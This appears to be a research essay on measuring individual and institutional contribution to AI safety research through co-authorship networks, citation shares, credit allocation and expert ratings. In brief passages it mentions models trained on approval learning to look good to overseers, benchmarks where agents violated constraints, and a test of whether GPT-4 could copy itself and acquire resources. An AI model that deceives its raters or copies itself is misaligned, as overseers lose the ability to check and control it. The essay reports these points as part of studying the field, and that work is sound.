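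Readers of the project objected mainly to the choice of papers. One estimated that including the publication lists of MATS and similar programs would add many papers the students had missed and bring the total to 400 or 500. MATS alone had contributed to about 185, nearly four times as many as it led at the three conferences. Another reader pointed out that about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda that is one of the 200. A collection of famous papers tends to make their authors look central. Universities may also look too central, because people on fellowships often give their university as their affiliation. The students agreed that they should repeat the analysis on a larger, less selective collection.

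Roytburg and Miller used a similar method to measure how much the safety and ethics communities depend on a few authors to connect them. They excluded authors with only one paper, found the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers, and counted how many passed through the best-connected authors. The top 5%, about 228 people, were on 88.1% of the chains, and the top 1%, about 46 people, were on 58.0%. Their abstract states that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections, but the results they report are for authors, not papers.

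Nearly all of the concentration arises because some people have many more co-authors than others, which would make them go-betweens for almost any two groups, not only safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller kept the network as it was and reassigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the top 5% were still on 86.4% of the chains, so the division between safety and ethics adds less than two percentage points. When they instead rewired the links at random, leaving each person with the same number of co-authors, the figure was 77.0%.

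The same check weakens Roytburg and Miller's claim that these connections are fragile. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of chains that passed through the top 1% fell to zero, but the same happened in the randomized networks. They nevertheless repeated the 5% and 85% figures in their 2026 conference version. These are probably the most quotable figures on concentration in the field, but readers can learn very little from them about who produces its research.

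### Citations

Citations allow a rough estimate of a top share for AI safety papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, trained a machine learning model to find AI safety articles among hundreds of millions of research articles. For 2019 to 2024, ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with at least one author at an American organization. These are 21% of the total, so there are about 56,000 AI safety articles in all.

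ETO gives separate figures for the top-cited articles, which ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* defines as the 10% with the most citations in each publication year. American organizations contributed to 1,643 of them, or 14% of all American articles. These average 235.3 citations, compared with 48.1 for American articles overall, so they hold about 68% of all citations to American AI safety research. The same arithmetic works for other countries:

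| Authors' country | Articles | Share of these in the world's top-cited 10% | Share of the country's citations held by those articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 14% | 68% |
| China | 6,772 | 14% | 65% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 10% | 59% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 13% | 63% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 54% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 14% | 66% |

Germany is the most convenient case because almost exactly a tenth of its articles are in the top-cited group. A log-normal distribution with σ of about 1.5 would match the German figures, and the top 1% of papers would then receive about 20% of the citations. The American and Chinese figures imply much the same σ. This distribution is more unequal than the one Radicchi and his colleagues found within single fields, where σ was about 1.14.

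But they had corrected for field and year, while ETO's totals combine subjects with very different citation practices, and articles from 2019 with articles from 2024, which have had five fewer years to be cited. Inequality among comparable AI safety papers is probably lower than in these figures.

The estimate is for papers and can't be converted into one for people. *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (Frahm and Shepelyansky, 2026) shows how much the two can differ in other fields. For a group of world-leading scientists, the top 10% of a person's articles receive 71% of their citations on average, and the top 1% receive 30%. So even an eminent researcher's papers mostly attract little attention. Citations are also unequal between people, at least in a broad enough group. At universities such as Princeton and Cambridge, about 10% of the scientists account for 65% of the citations,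 while the less-cited half account for 3%. Making the same calculation for AI safety would first require deciding which papers and authors belong to the field.

Organizations rank differently by citations than by number of papers. Carnegie Mellon University has the most articles in ETO's data, 646, which is only about 1% of the total. An entry that appears to be Google's has 363 articles but more total citations, because its articles average 199.5 citations each, compared with 90.3 for Carnegie Mellon's.

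*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when it compared five AI companies with six American universities. It covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. It divided each paper and its citations among institutions by their share of the authors, so a company with two of a paper's four authors received half the credit. Counted this way, the universities produced 438 papers and the companies 255, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities.

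Strauss and colleagues found that a handful of companies receive more citations for research on AI safety and reliability, which they call AI governance, than six leading universities. They conclude that this research is highly concentrated within those companies, but their data can't establish how concentrated the field is, because they sampled only papers from eleven institutions they chose in advance. ETO's broader data include thousands of articles from other institutions.

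The study's database had no citation count for OpenAI's work on training language models to follow instructions, whose main paper had about 13,000 citations. OpenAI's recorded total for all its generative AI research was 17,709. Adding the missing citations would raise the total to about 30,700, and this paper would account for 42% of it. The paper has as many citations as roughly 590 average papers on generative AI from the six universities. When citations are this unequal, a researcher who compares organizations should check the ten most-cited papers by hand before checking the others.

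### Where the field ends

For 2019 to 2024, ETO counts nearly a hundred times as many AI safety articles as the classification of the three conferences, which found 585. This is partly because ETO covers every kind of venue, but also because it defines safety very broadly. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* includes algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning among the prominent topics, while the conference classification mostly puts these under ethics or reliability.

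Results can shift even when the definition stays broad. ETO put the American share of AI safety articles at 40% for 2017 to 2022, 30% for 2018 to 2023 and 21% for 2019 to 2024. The 30% share implies about 13,500 American articles and the 21% share only 11,829, even though the later period replaces 2018 with 2024, when the field was much larger. Changes in record-keeping must explain some of the fall, and ETO says in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* that the newest edition uses more accurate data on authors' affiliations.

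A narrow definition brings different problems. An earlier database of research from 2016 to 2020 aimed to include only work motivated by the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. Its compilers found papers largely by asking 17 safety organizations what they had produced. One researcher complained that the database included AugMix, a 2019 robustness paper by Dan Hendrycks and others, some of them at DeepMind. It left out another 2019 paper with the same first author, no DeepMind co-authors and four times as many citations, which would have topped that year's list by a wide margin.

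The compilers replied that neither kind of paper belonged, since both would probably have appeared even if nobody had been worried about transformative AI. The critic pointed out that they would then also have to remove about half of DeepMind's papers from the database, and the compilers accepted that most of those should go. So one decision about which papers count as safety research could either put a junior researcher at the top of the field or remove much of a leading organization's output.

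Some collections use organizations to decide which papers to include. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) adds work from 35 labs and selected authors to an existing set of AI safety papers. This is a reasonable way to find relevant papers, but it can't be used to measure how much of the field those labs produce, because their papers are included automatically and everyone else's have to be found.

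The border matters more each year because most of the growth in conference papers now comes from outside the established safety organizations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a connection to an organization or funder on the compilers' list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 with available text did. The annual number of papers with such a connection rose by 145, while the number without one rose by 800, about 85% of the growth. The compilers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, which is too few to change this pattern.

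Whether this makes the field less concentrated depends on how valuable the outsiders' papers are. A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* guessed that safety researchers connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, produce about 70% of the value of safety work. If that were true of the tracked group, which accounts for 26% of the conference papers, its average paper would be between six and seven times as valuable as the average untracked one, and the field would be far more concentrated than a count of papers suggests. If all the papers are equally valuable, nearly three quarters of the value comes from people outside the tracked group.

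The compilers wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, which might have helped settle this, but they found that language models judged it poorly and that human judges sometimes disagreed with one another.

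## Team size and the measurement of individual contribution

Anyone who counts papers or citations per researcher has to decide how to split the credit for joint work. A paper with five authors gets the same citations whether one of them had the idea and ran the experiments or all five shared the work equally. How unequal researchers look therefore depends partly on how the credit is split. This choice matters a great deal in AI safety, where the 200 well-known papers in the co-authorship study had 1,815 different authors, at least nine per paper on average.

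### Do teams do better work?

The average science or engineering paper in the Web of Science, a large database of scholarly articles, had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Even among mathematicians, who have a reputation for working alone, the share of papers written by teams rose from 19% to 57%.

Team papers also attract more citations than solo papers. In science and engineering, they received 1.7 times as many in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. Excluding self-citations lowers such ratios by only 5 to 10%. In the 1950s, a solo paper was still more likely than a team paper to be among the most highly cited. By 2000, a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to reach 1,000 citations.

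These figures are for papers, and the comparison reverses when citations are counted per author. Team papers in 2000 had at least 3.5 authors on average, so if the citations are split equally, each author got at most about 0.6 times as many as a solo author. This doesn't show that teamwork makes researchers less productive, since a team may finish several papers in the time one person needs to finish one.

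Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, looked for a difference that citation counts miss. Some papers send a field in a new direction, while others develop ideas it already has. To tell them apart, they used a disruption index, which sorts later papers into those that cite the new paper but none of its references (nᵢ), those that cite both (nⱼ) and those that cite only the references (nₖ):

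D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) ÷ (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

If 50 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both it and its references, and 40 cite only its references, D is 0.4. D runs from −1 to 1. The paper that introduced a well-known model of self-organized criticality scores 0.86, because most later authors cite it without its sources. A paper that reported a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that physicists had predicted decades earlier, has about as many citations but scores −0.58.

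Across 24 million journal articles, disruption fell steadily with team size. Of solo-authored papers, 8.6% were among the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of ten-author papers. But the ten-author papers were 50% more likely than average to be among the most cited.

Wu and colleagues found most of the effect of team size within individual careers, with the same people writing more disruptive papers in small teams than in large ones. The result is therefore little help in identifying disruptive people, and gives little reason to back brilliant individuals. Engineering and computer science, the fields closest to technical AI safety, were consistent exceptions to the pattern. Researchers in those fields publish mostly at conferences, and the database held only journal articles.

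Later researchers questioned the pattern itself. When a paper has more references, those who cite it are more likely to also cite at least one of them, which lowers D even if the work is just as original. Reference lists and author lists have both grown longer over the decades. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) found that the link between team size and disruption was very small and turned positive for teams of eight or more.

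Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to settle the disagreement between Wu's group and Petersen's, which had used different databases, citation windows and control variables. They ran the analysis under many equally defensible combinations of such choices. They found that larger teams tended to score lower, but by so little that they doubted the difference mattered in practice.

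Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, reached the opposite conclusion to Wu's. They randomly deleted references from papers by larger teams until the lists were as short as those of solo authors, and disruption then rose with team size. They also built a version of the index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. This version separated Nobel-winning and other celebrated papers from ordinary ones better than the original. Scores on this version also rose with team size in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s.

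Part of this reversal may also be an artefact. An author who cites only ten works probably picks the ones the paper depends on most. Ten works drawn at random from a list of forty will miss some of those, which makes the paper look more original than it is. Huang and Xie acknowledge that the deletion changes which kinds of references remain. Funders shouldn't use the disruption index to choose between teams and lone researchers, because even the direction of the effect is disputed.

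### Three ways to split the credit

Suppose five papers have 60 citations each. Ines, a mentor, writes four of them, each with a different fellow (Kofi, Lena, Marek and Priya). Tom, an engineer, is also an author on the papers with Kofi, Lena and Marek. All four papers list the fellow first and Ines last. Wen writes the fifth paper alone.

The table shows how much credit each author gets if all receive full credit, if they share it equally, and if it depends on author order. In the last two columns, the first or last author gets half the credit and the others split the rest.

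| | Full credit | Equal shares | Half to first author | Half to last author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 240 | 90 | 75 | 120 |
| Tom | 180 | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Kofi, Lena and Marek, each | 60 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| Priya | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Wen | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Ines's share of all credit | 33% | 30% | 25% | 40% |

The papers are equally successful, so the gaps come entirely from who is listed as an author and how the credit is split. Giving every author full credit puts Wen, who wrote a paper alone, level with Kofi, who wrote one with two other people. Splitting the credit equally corrects this, but it treats Ines's contribution to each paper as equal to the fellow's, which gives her too much credit if she only read the drafts and too little if she had the idea.

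Switching from full credit to equal shares can change measured inequality only when team sizes vary, because full credit favours people who work in large teams. If every paper had the same number of authors, the switch would divide everyone's score by that number and leave every top share unchanged.

Weighting credit by author position requires a convention, and conventions differ between fields. *Collective credit allocation in science* (Shen and Barabási, 2014) notes that biologists usually give most of the credit to the first and last authors, while in parts of physics authors are listed from largest contribution to smallest. Particle physicists list authors alphabetically. Nautilus' *The Problem with Scientific Credit* gives the example of the 137-author paper that reported the discovery of the W and Z particles, for which the 105th and 126th authors received the Nobel Prize.

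### Working out individual ability from changing teams

None of these rules accounts for how a team's result depends on its members, which varies with the task. Bradley and Aguinis use the psychologist Ivan Steiner's classification, in which members' efforts add up on some tasks, the best member decides the result on others, and the weakest member decides it on others still, much as in Kremer's O-ring model. The shape of the distribution does little to distinguish these cases, since Bradley and Aguinis found lopsided distributions both where a team's performance was the sum of individual scores and where it was a joint result.

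Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones estimated the relationship from 24 million research articles and 3.9 million US patents in *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (2019). In their model, each person has an individual level, a, measured in citations. A team's result is a generalized mean of its members' levels, multiplied by a factor b that depends on the size of the team:

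team result = b × [(a₁ᵏ + … + aₙᵏ) ÷ n]^(1/k)

The exponent k determines whose level counts most. For two people with levels of 10 and 90, and with b set to 1, the results are:

| k | What the formula becomes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| very large | the best member's level | 90 |
| 1 | the ordinary average | 50 |
| close to 0 | the geometric mean | 30 |
| −1 | the harmonic mean | 18 |
| very negative | the weakest member's level | 10 |

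Changes in collaborators make it possible to estimate each person's level. Suppose A and B write a paper that gets 18 citations, A and C write another that gets 18, and B and C write one that gets 90. If k is −1, the only levels that fit are 10 for A and 90 each for B and C. An ordinary average would fit only if A's level were −54, which is impossible. Three papers are too few to determine both k and the levels, but millions of papers with overlapping authors are enough to estimate them.

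Ahmadpoor and Jones found that the best-fitting k was typically close to −1, so a team's citations depended more on its less-cited members than on its most-cited one. Teams did substantially better than their members did alone, but this advantage shrank as the gap between members grew. In every field, people tended to work with others at a similar level. The individual index also predicted citations to papers outside the sample better than existing measures did, and was better at identifying members of the US National Academy of Sciences.

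If they are right, ordinary counting can make individuals look more equal than they are. In the example, equal shares would give A 18 citations and the other two 54 each, so a ninefold difference in level would look threefold. (Full credit gives the same ratio.)

However, the method works poorly for exceptional people in weak teams. If the person at 90 were at 900, a paper with the partner at 10 would get just under 20 citations instead of 18. A record of only such papers would barely distinguish a good researcher from an extraordinary one. The method also can't separate the contributions of two people who only publish together.

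The low exponent is some evidence that readers don't mostly cite famous names, because if they did, the best-known author should have dominated. But it may not mean that weaker members hold teams back. Senior researchers may save their best ideas for strong collaborators and give the less promising ones to beginners, which would produce the same pattern. The loss to colleagues when a star researcher dies is cleaner evidence of one person's contribution, because nobody chose to end the collaboration.

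### Credit as the field sees it

Shen and Barabási's method uses other scientists' citations to divide the credit for a joint paper among its authors. It collects the later papers that cite the joint paper and lists every work they cite, including the joint paper itself. Each work earns one point for every one of these later papers that cites it. The method splits these points equally among the work's authors. Suppose A and B write a paper that ten others cite, and five of those ten also cite a paper by A alone. The joint paper earns A and B five points each, and the solo paper earns A another five, so A gets two thirds of the credit.

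They tried this on 63 Nobel-winning papers with more than one author, using only citations from before the prize. In 51 of them, the author with the most credit was a laureate. The failures are informative too. For a 1985 physics paper by Steven Chu, Arthur Ashkin and three others, the method gave Ashkin 40% of the credit and Chu 24%, although Chu got the 1997 prize. Ashkin had published important earlier papers on the subject, which people kept citing along with the joint one. When Shen and Barabási counted only papers published after 1985, Chu came out ahead. (Ashkin won a Nobel Prize of his own in 2018.)

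The method assigns 25% of the credit for the paper that announced the discovery of pulsars to Antony Hewish, who won the prize, and 19% to Jocelyn Bell, the student who first noticed the signals. Shen and Barabási regard this as agreement between the committee and the scientific community. The method measures whom scientists credit, which may differ from who made the discovery. Most laureates' shares of their old papers rose after they won, though the work had not changed. As a measure of contribution, the method will therefore tend to exaggerate inequality between established researchers and their junior co-authors.

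The method also depends on citations. *Solving the cold-start problem in scientific credit allocation*, by Xing, Wang and colleagues, presents a variant for new papers and tests it on work by Nobel laureates in physics. Most AI safety papers are a few years old, and many of their first authors have no other citable work.

### Laboratories, mentors and unpublished work

OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions has 20 authors and about 13,000 citations. Giving every author full credit assigns each of them 13,000 citations, more than most researchers get in a career, while dividing the credit equally assigns each of them 650. Full credit exaggerates the gap between people who work on large laboratory papers and everyone else, and equal division reduces it. Both methods hide any inequality among the 20, because they give the same credit to whoever had the main ideas and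 whoever helped with a single experiment.

The rule for crediting co-authored papers also affects comparisons between organizations. When Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper by institutions' share of its authors, the number of papers credited to the eleven companies and universities they studied fell by about two fifths, because the remaining credit went to co-authors at other institutions.

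Statements of what each author did would be more useful than either rule, and some journals require them. In studies of these statements, people at the top of hierarchical teams tend to have higher output, while the average author tends to have higher output in flatter teams. So the way a laboratory organizes its work may affect how unequal its researchers appear.

Mentors' contributions are harder to measure. Suppose a mentor supervises eight fellows a year for three years, and each fellow writes one paper with her and two other people. She has 24 papers and each fellow has one. Dividing the credit equally leaves the ratio at 24 to 1, because every paper has four authors. That ratio probably exaggerates inequality in output, since the fellows do most of the work on each paper. It also exaggerates inequality in impact if the fellows would have written equally good papers with someone else.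 But if the papers were worth writing because of her choice of questions, the ratio could be too low. Ahmadpoor and Jones's method would not help much, because she always works with beginners.

Some people's work never appears in a paper. Engineers build the systems others use to run experiments, and managers decide whom to hire and which projects get computing power. Counting these people as zeros makes the field look more unequal. For example, if output among those who publish is log-normal with σ = 1, the top 10% of them produce 39% of the total. If the count also includes an equal number of colleagues who publish nothing, the top 10% of the combined group produce 56%.

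Leaving these people out avoids that distortion, but it can make impact look more equal than it is. A research manager who moves thirty people from a useless project to a valuable one may do more to reduce AI risk than any one of them, but she won't appear in the data. Researchers whose best work stays inside a company won't appear either, and this is becoming more common as AI companies keep more of their findings private.

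## Whether citations and attention track reductions in AI risk

Anyone who uses citations to find the people reducing AI risk assumes that researchers cite the work they use, that they use the work with the most scientific value, and that scientific value in this field means lower risk. Even if all three assumptions are roughly true, the inference can still be poor. If the correlation at each step is 0.7 and the errors are independent across steps, the correlation between citations and reduced risk is 0.7³, or about 0.34. With 0.5 at each step, it is about 0.13.

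### Citations and use

Most citations reflect little influence on the paper that cites them. In *Status drives how we cite* (2020), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues asked 9,380 authors how much particular references had influenced their papers. For 54% of the references, respondents reported minor influence at most, such as an extra sentence in the discussion.

Citations can still be useful for ranking papers even though most don't mark a major influence, such as the choice of theory or method. A citation is more likely to mark one when the cited paper is highly cited, so citation counts, if anything, understate how unequal influence is. The chance was 6.2% for a paper with only one citation and 15.6% per citation for a paper with 1,000, and the fitted curve implies about 8.5% per citation for a paper with ten. At these rates, one paper with 1,000 citations would have had a major influence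 on about 156 others, while a hundred papers with ten citations each would have had a major influence on about 85 in total.

Only about 15% of the authors who received the survey finished it, and computer science was not among the 15 fields it focused on. People may also be more willing to acknowledge the influence of a famous paper than that of an obscure one.

### Use and scientific value

Researchers can't read everything, so they rely partly on reputation. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) notes that they tend to pick highly cited papers to read. Teplitskiy and colleagues asked respondents to rate the quality of papers they had chosen to cite, after showing a random 15% of respondents each paper's citation count. Those who saw the counts gave lower ratings to papers in the less-cited half, and about the same ratings to the rest. Those who did not see the counts perceived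 little difference in quality between highly cited and rarely cited papers. Respondents had presumably not cited the worst papers, but the results still make it hard to believe that a paper with a hundred times the citations is close to a hundred times as good.

Reviewers at machine learning conferences do no better at predicting citations. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence compared reviewers' scores for papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014 with the papers' later citations. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but found one among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. They concluded that reviewers could recognise poor papers but not good ones. Citations may also be a bad measure of quality once a paper is good enough.

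Citations and expert judgement agree more closely about large groups than about individuals. Vincent Traag and Ludo Waltman found in 2019 that citations matched expert panels' ratings of British universities fairly well in physics, clinical medicine and public health. Averaging over hundreds of papers cancels many errors that remain when a funder assesses one person.

The best evidence for citations as a measure of impact comes from outside academia. In *Science Quality and the Value of Inventions* (2019), Poege, Harhoff and colleagues matched 4.8 million patented inventions with 43 million scientific publications. They counted only citations from a paper's first three years, so that a successful patent could not inflate the count by drawing attention to the paper. Patents almost never referred to papers with below-median citations, but they referred to about 40% of the top 1% and 80% of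 the top 0.01%.

Patents that drew on science in the top 10% averaged 10.1 citations from later US patents, versus 4.9 for those that drew on the bottom 10%. Patent citations may also reflect fame, and the gap is only 35% on a measure based on how the owner's share price moved when the patent was granted. The study is descriptive, so it can't show that better science caused the better inventions. But early citations do seem to predict usefulness, though usually to companies selling products.

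Citations are least reliable for unusual work. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, examined 661,643 papers from 2001. They measured novelty by whether a paper's references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to journals from distant subjects. After 15 years, the most novel 1% of papers in each field had 57% higher odds of being among the top 1% by citations than papers with no new combinations. But when citations were counted over less than three years, the highly novel papers were less likely to reach the top 1%, and they pulled ahead only from the fourth year. Their eventual advantage came from citations in other fields, and they never gained one in their own.

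More than two fifths of the safety papers at the three main conferences are from 2026. A ranking of AI safety researchers by citations therefore relies heavily on the first years after publication, when novel work gets relatively few citations.

Citations may also become weaker evidence of use as researchers let language models draft their literature reviews. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment with eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model received random sets of 30 papers from a pool of 120 about knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to copy a large one. The titles and abstracts were real, but the authors and years were not, and the models saw no citation counts. They could cite at most ten papers from each set.

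Each model gave 23.3% to 30.2% of its citations to the twelve papers it cited most, compared with 15.6% under random choice. Models from different companies largely preferred the same papers, and favoured core methods and theory over applications. Mixing the eleven models equally removed only 28% of the excess overlap between reference lists.

Eight human experts did part of the same task, and their choices were close to random. But one expert completed 41 of the group's 53 sets, and careless clicking would produce the same result. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that models share preferences than that experts don't. It also covers only one topic and only papers with 50 to 500 citations. If the pattern does carry over to AI safety, citations there could become more unequal without any change in whose work is useful.

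### A famous paper with a disputed effect on risk

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and four colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, has thousands of citations and obvious scientific value. It deals with goals nobody knows how to write down. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, gives the example of a cleaning robot whose only goal is to minimise dust. It might throw out dusty valuables, or rip open a sofa cushion to get at the dust inside.

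In the 2017 method, a person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A separate model learns to predict these choices, and the system learns to do what that model predicts the person would prefer. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

OpenAI later used the method to train language models to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The models were now better at doing what people wanted and much easier to sell, and ChatGPT followed soon afterwards.

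Critics think the commercial effect did more harm than the technical advance did good. Chatbots brought money and competition into AI development, which leaves less time to solve the harder safety problems. The method may also hide those problems, since a model trained on people's approval learns to look good to them, and they can't check everything it does.

Christiano defended the work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that RLHF was the simplest approach with a chance of working, and that researchers needed a working version before they could study its failures and develop something better. He thought it had little effect on the speed of AI progress, because companies would have found other ways to make their models useful.

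Garfinkel's robot example gives some support to both sides. Nobody would buy the robot until someone solved the dust problem, so companies have a strong reason to fund at least some safety research. But a partial solution may be enough for them to start selling the robot.

Much of the disagreement is about how much the paper sped up the arrival of chatbots, which nobody can observe. People who accept Christiano's defence should rank the paper near the top of the field by impact, and people who think it did net harm should rank it near the bottom, but its citation count is the same either way.

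### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for the same entanglement in the benchmarks researchers use to measure safety. They titled their paper *Safetywashing*, a term for passing off general improvements in AI as progress on safety.

They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, into one capability score per model. They weighted the tests to make the models' combined scores differ as much as possible, and the result captured about 71% of the variation. They then checked whether safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order as the capability score. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and −1 means it is reversed. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

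| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
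| Sycophancy | not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the first five benchmarks in the table correlated with capability at least as strongly as ordinary capability tests do. A developer could improve its scores on those five benchmarks just by training a larger model.

The GPQA benchmark was meant to help researchers study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Developers now use it mostly to test scientific knowledge, and if it is counted as safety research, its citation total will include citations from that use.

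However, the analysis compares models, and a research method may improve a score without making a model more capable. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy across chat models is 0.96, but it may still be a fair way to compare techniques applied to one model. High correlations are therefore a reason to distrust rising scores, but much weaker evidence that the research behind a benchmark was useless.

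Later results are mixed. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 newer models on benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools. In one benchmark, a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. Balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe records equal weight, correlated at 0.71 with general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe correlated at only 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models they tested. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.33 like Discrim-Eval's is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to above 0.6, so the high values in *Safetywashing* are more trustworthy than the low ones.

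There is also more evidence that some kinds of safety do not improve automatically as models become more capable. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites several benchmarks on which more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more. When *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families, the newer model misbehaved less in five families and more in four. So some problems do seem to need safety research because general progress won't solve them, but citations are a poor guide to who is doing that research.

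*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) raises the more basic problem that the knowledge a model needs to tutor chemistry students can also help someone do harm. A score on a fixed set of questions can't show whether a model's better knowledge of chemistry makes the world safer, because that depends on who uses the model and what safeguards surround it.

### Work that earns few citations

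Some of the work most likely to change what companies do barely appears in citation databases. In 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI described the tests in its technical report, and citations to that report are credited to OpenAI. An evaluation that persuades a company to cancel a release may never become public.

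Researchers can also contribute a great deal to AI companies' safety policies without writing a citable paper. The team behind the GPT-4 tests, now an independent organization called METR, helped develop responsible scaling policies, in which a company says what safeguards it must have before it trains or releases more dangerous models. Anthropic adopted one in 2023, and other large developers published similar frameworks. How much these policies reduce risk depends on whether companies still follow them when doing so becomes expensive.

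Citation databases also miss unpublished company work and most forum posts. Forums show each post's vote count, but votes are another form of recognition, and seeing them may influence readers much as citation counts influenced respondents in Teplitskiy's survey.

### Ratings, adoption and model-based scores

Experts could read the work and rate how much it reduces risk. That is at least the right question, and experts can consider unpublished work if a company lets them see it. But the experts would need to agree with one another, and the human judges in the conference count did not always agree. Nobody has checked such ratings against actual reductions in risk, because no measure of those reductions exists.

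A busy evaluator may instead judge a paper by where it appeared. In *Analysis of citation dynamics reveals that you do not receive enough recognition*, Arabi, Ni and Hutchins found that about half of the biomedical researchers in their data had never published in a journal whose papers average at least 15 citations a year, though many had written papers that were cited just as well. The study compared one citation measure with another, so it can't show which papers were good, but it does show that filtering by prestigious venue excludes many more researchers than even filtering by citations.

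Adoption by developers is closer to impact than citations are, since a safety technique can hardly make models safer if no developer uses it. But developers adopt what suits them. Learning from human preferences is very widely adopted, and its effect on AI risk is still disputed. Developers may also misuse what they adopt. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes questions with clear answers, which its creators meant only as a contrast to the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind used scores on the clear questions as a measure of safety, although those scores correlate with capability at 0.77.

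Scoring papers with language models is cheap, but in the conference count the models rated relevance to existential risk poorly. Averaging several models' scores may not help much, because agreement between models is not evidence that they are right. In the experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, models from different companies agreed because they shared a preference, and even the invented surname on a paper slightly affected how often GPT-5 mini cited it.

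### Volume and relevance

People also disagree about how much academia contributes to AI safety because they disagree about how much of its work is relevant. One forum essay argued that the contribution could be large even after a steep discount for relevance, because the dedicated safety community is small even compared with a single academic subfield, and academic work on making current systems reliable overlaps with work on the safety of more advanced ones. The essay's author counted researchers for lack of a better measure, and said that any measure of progress on the actual problem would be an improvement. The essay prompted the guess that researchers connected with effective altruism do 70% of the valuable work.

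Critics accepted much of this but thought the discount was far too small. They believed that the core problems need people deliberately working on them, and that research with another purpose rarely helps. One critic noted that the essay listed nine academic contributions over two decades, and then two from the dedicated community in the previous year alone that seemed more important.

Academia's share of the total value depends heavily on how much less valuable its work is than the dedicated community's. If academics do ten times as much work, and that work is 80% less valuable on average, academia still produces two thirds of the total value. If it is 98% less valuable, academia's share falls to a sixth. For the dedicated community to produce 70% of the value, academic work would have to be about 96% less valuable. One participant in the debate thought the loss from not having AI risk in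 mind could be anything from 10% to 98%.

Academia's defenders can point to research on ageing, where most progress probably comes from general biomedical research because there is so much more of it. That comparison works if one line of research can substitute for another. But if safe AI requires solving several separate problems, a thousand papers on one will not make up for having none on another. The critics seem right that relevance matters more than volume here. Anyone can count papers to within a factor of two or three, but reasonable people differ by a factor of 45 about how relevant those papers are.

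### How far off citations could be

A simple model gives a sense of the possible error. Among scientists with long careers, the top 1% receive 7.2% of the citations, which corresponds to a log-normal with σ of 0.87. Suppose this is also true of AI safety researchers. Suppose too that a researcher's scientific value is proportional to citations raised to the power β, and that impact is this value multiplied by a relevance factor, which is log-normal with spread τ and unrelated to citations. Then:

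σ of impact = √(0.87²β² + τ²)

If scientific value is proportional to citations raised to the power β, a hundred times the citations means a hundred times the value when β = 1, but only ten times the value when β = 0.5. The lower value of β could apply if, perhaps, the rest of the difference in citations reflects status.

| β | τ | Top 1% share of impact | Correlation of citations with impact (both as logarithms) |
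|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 3% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11% | 0.40 |
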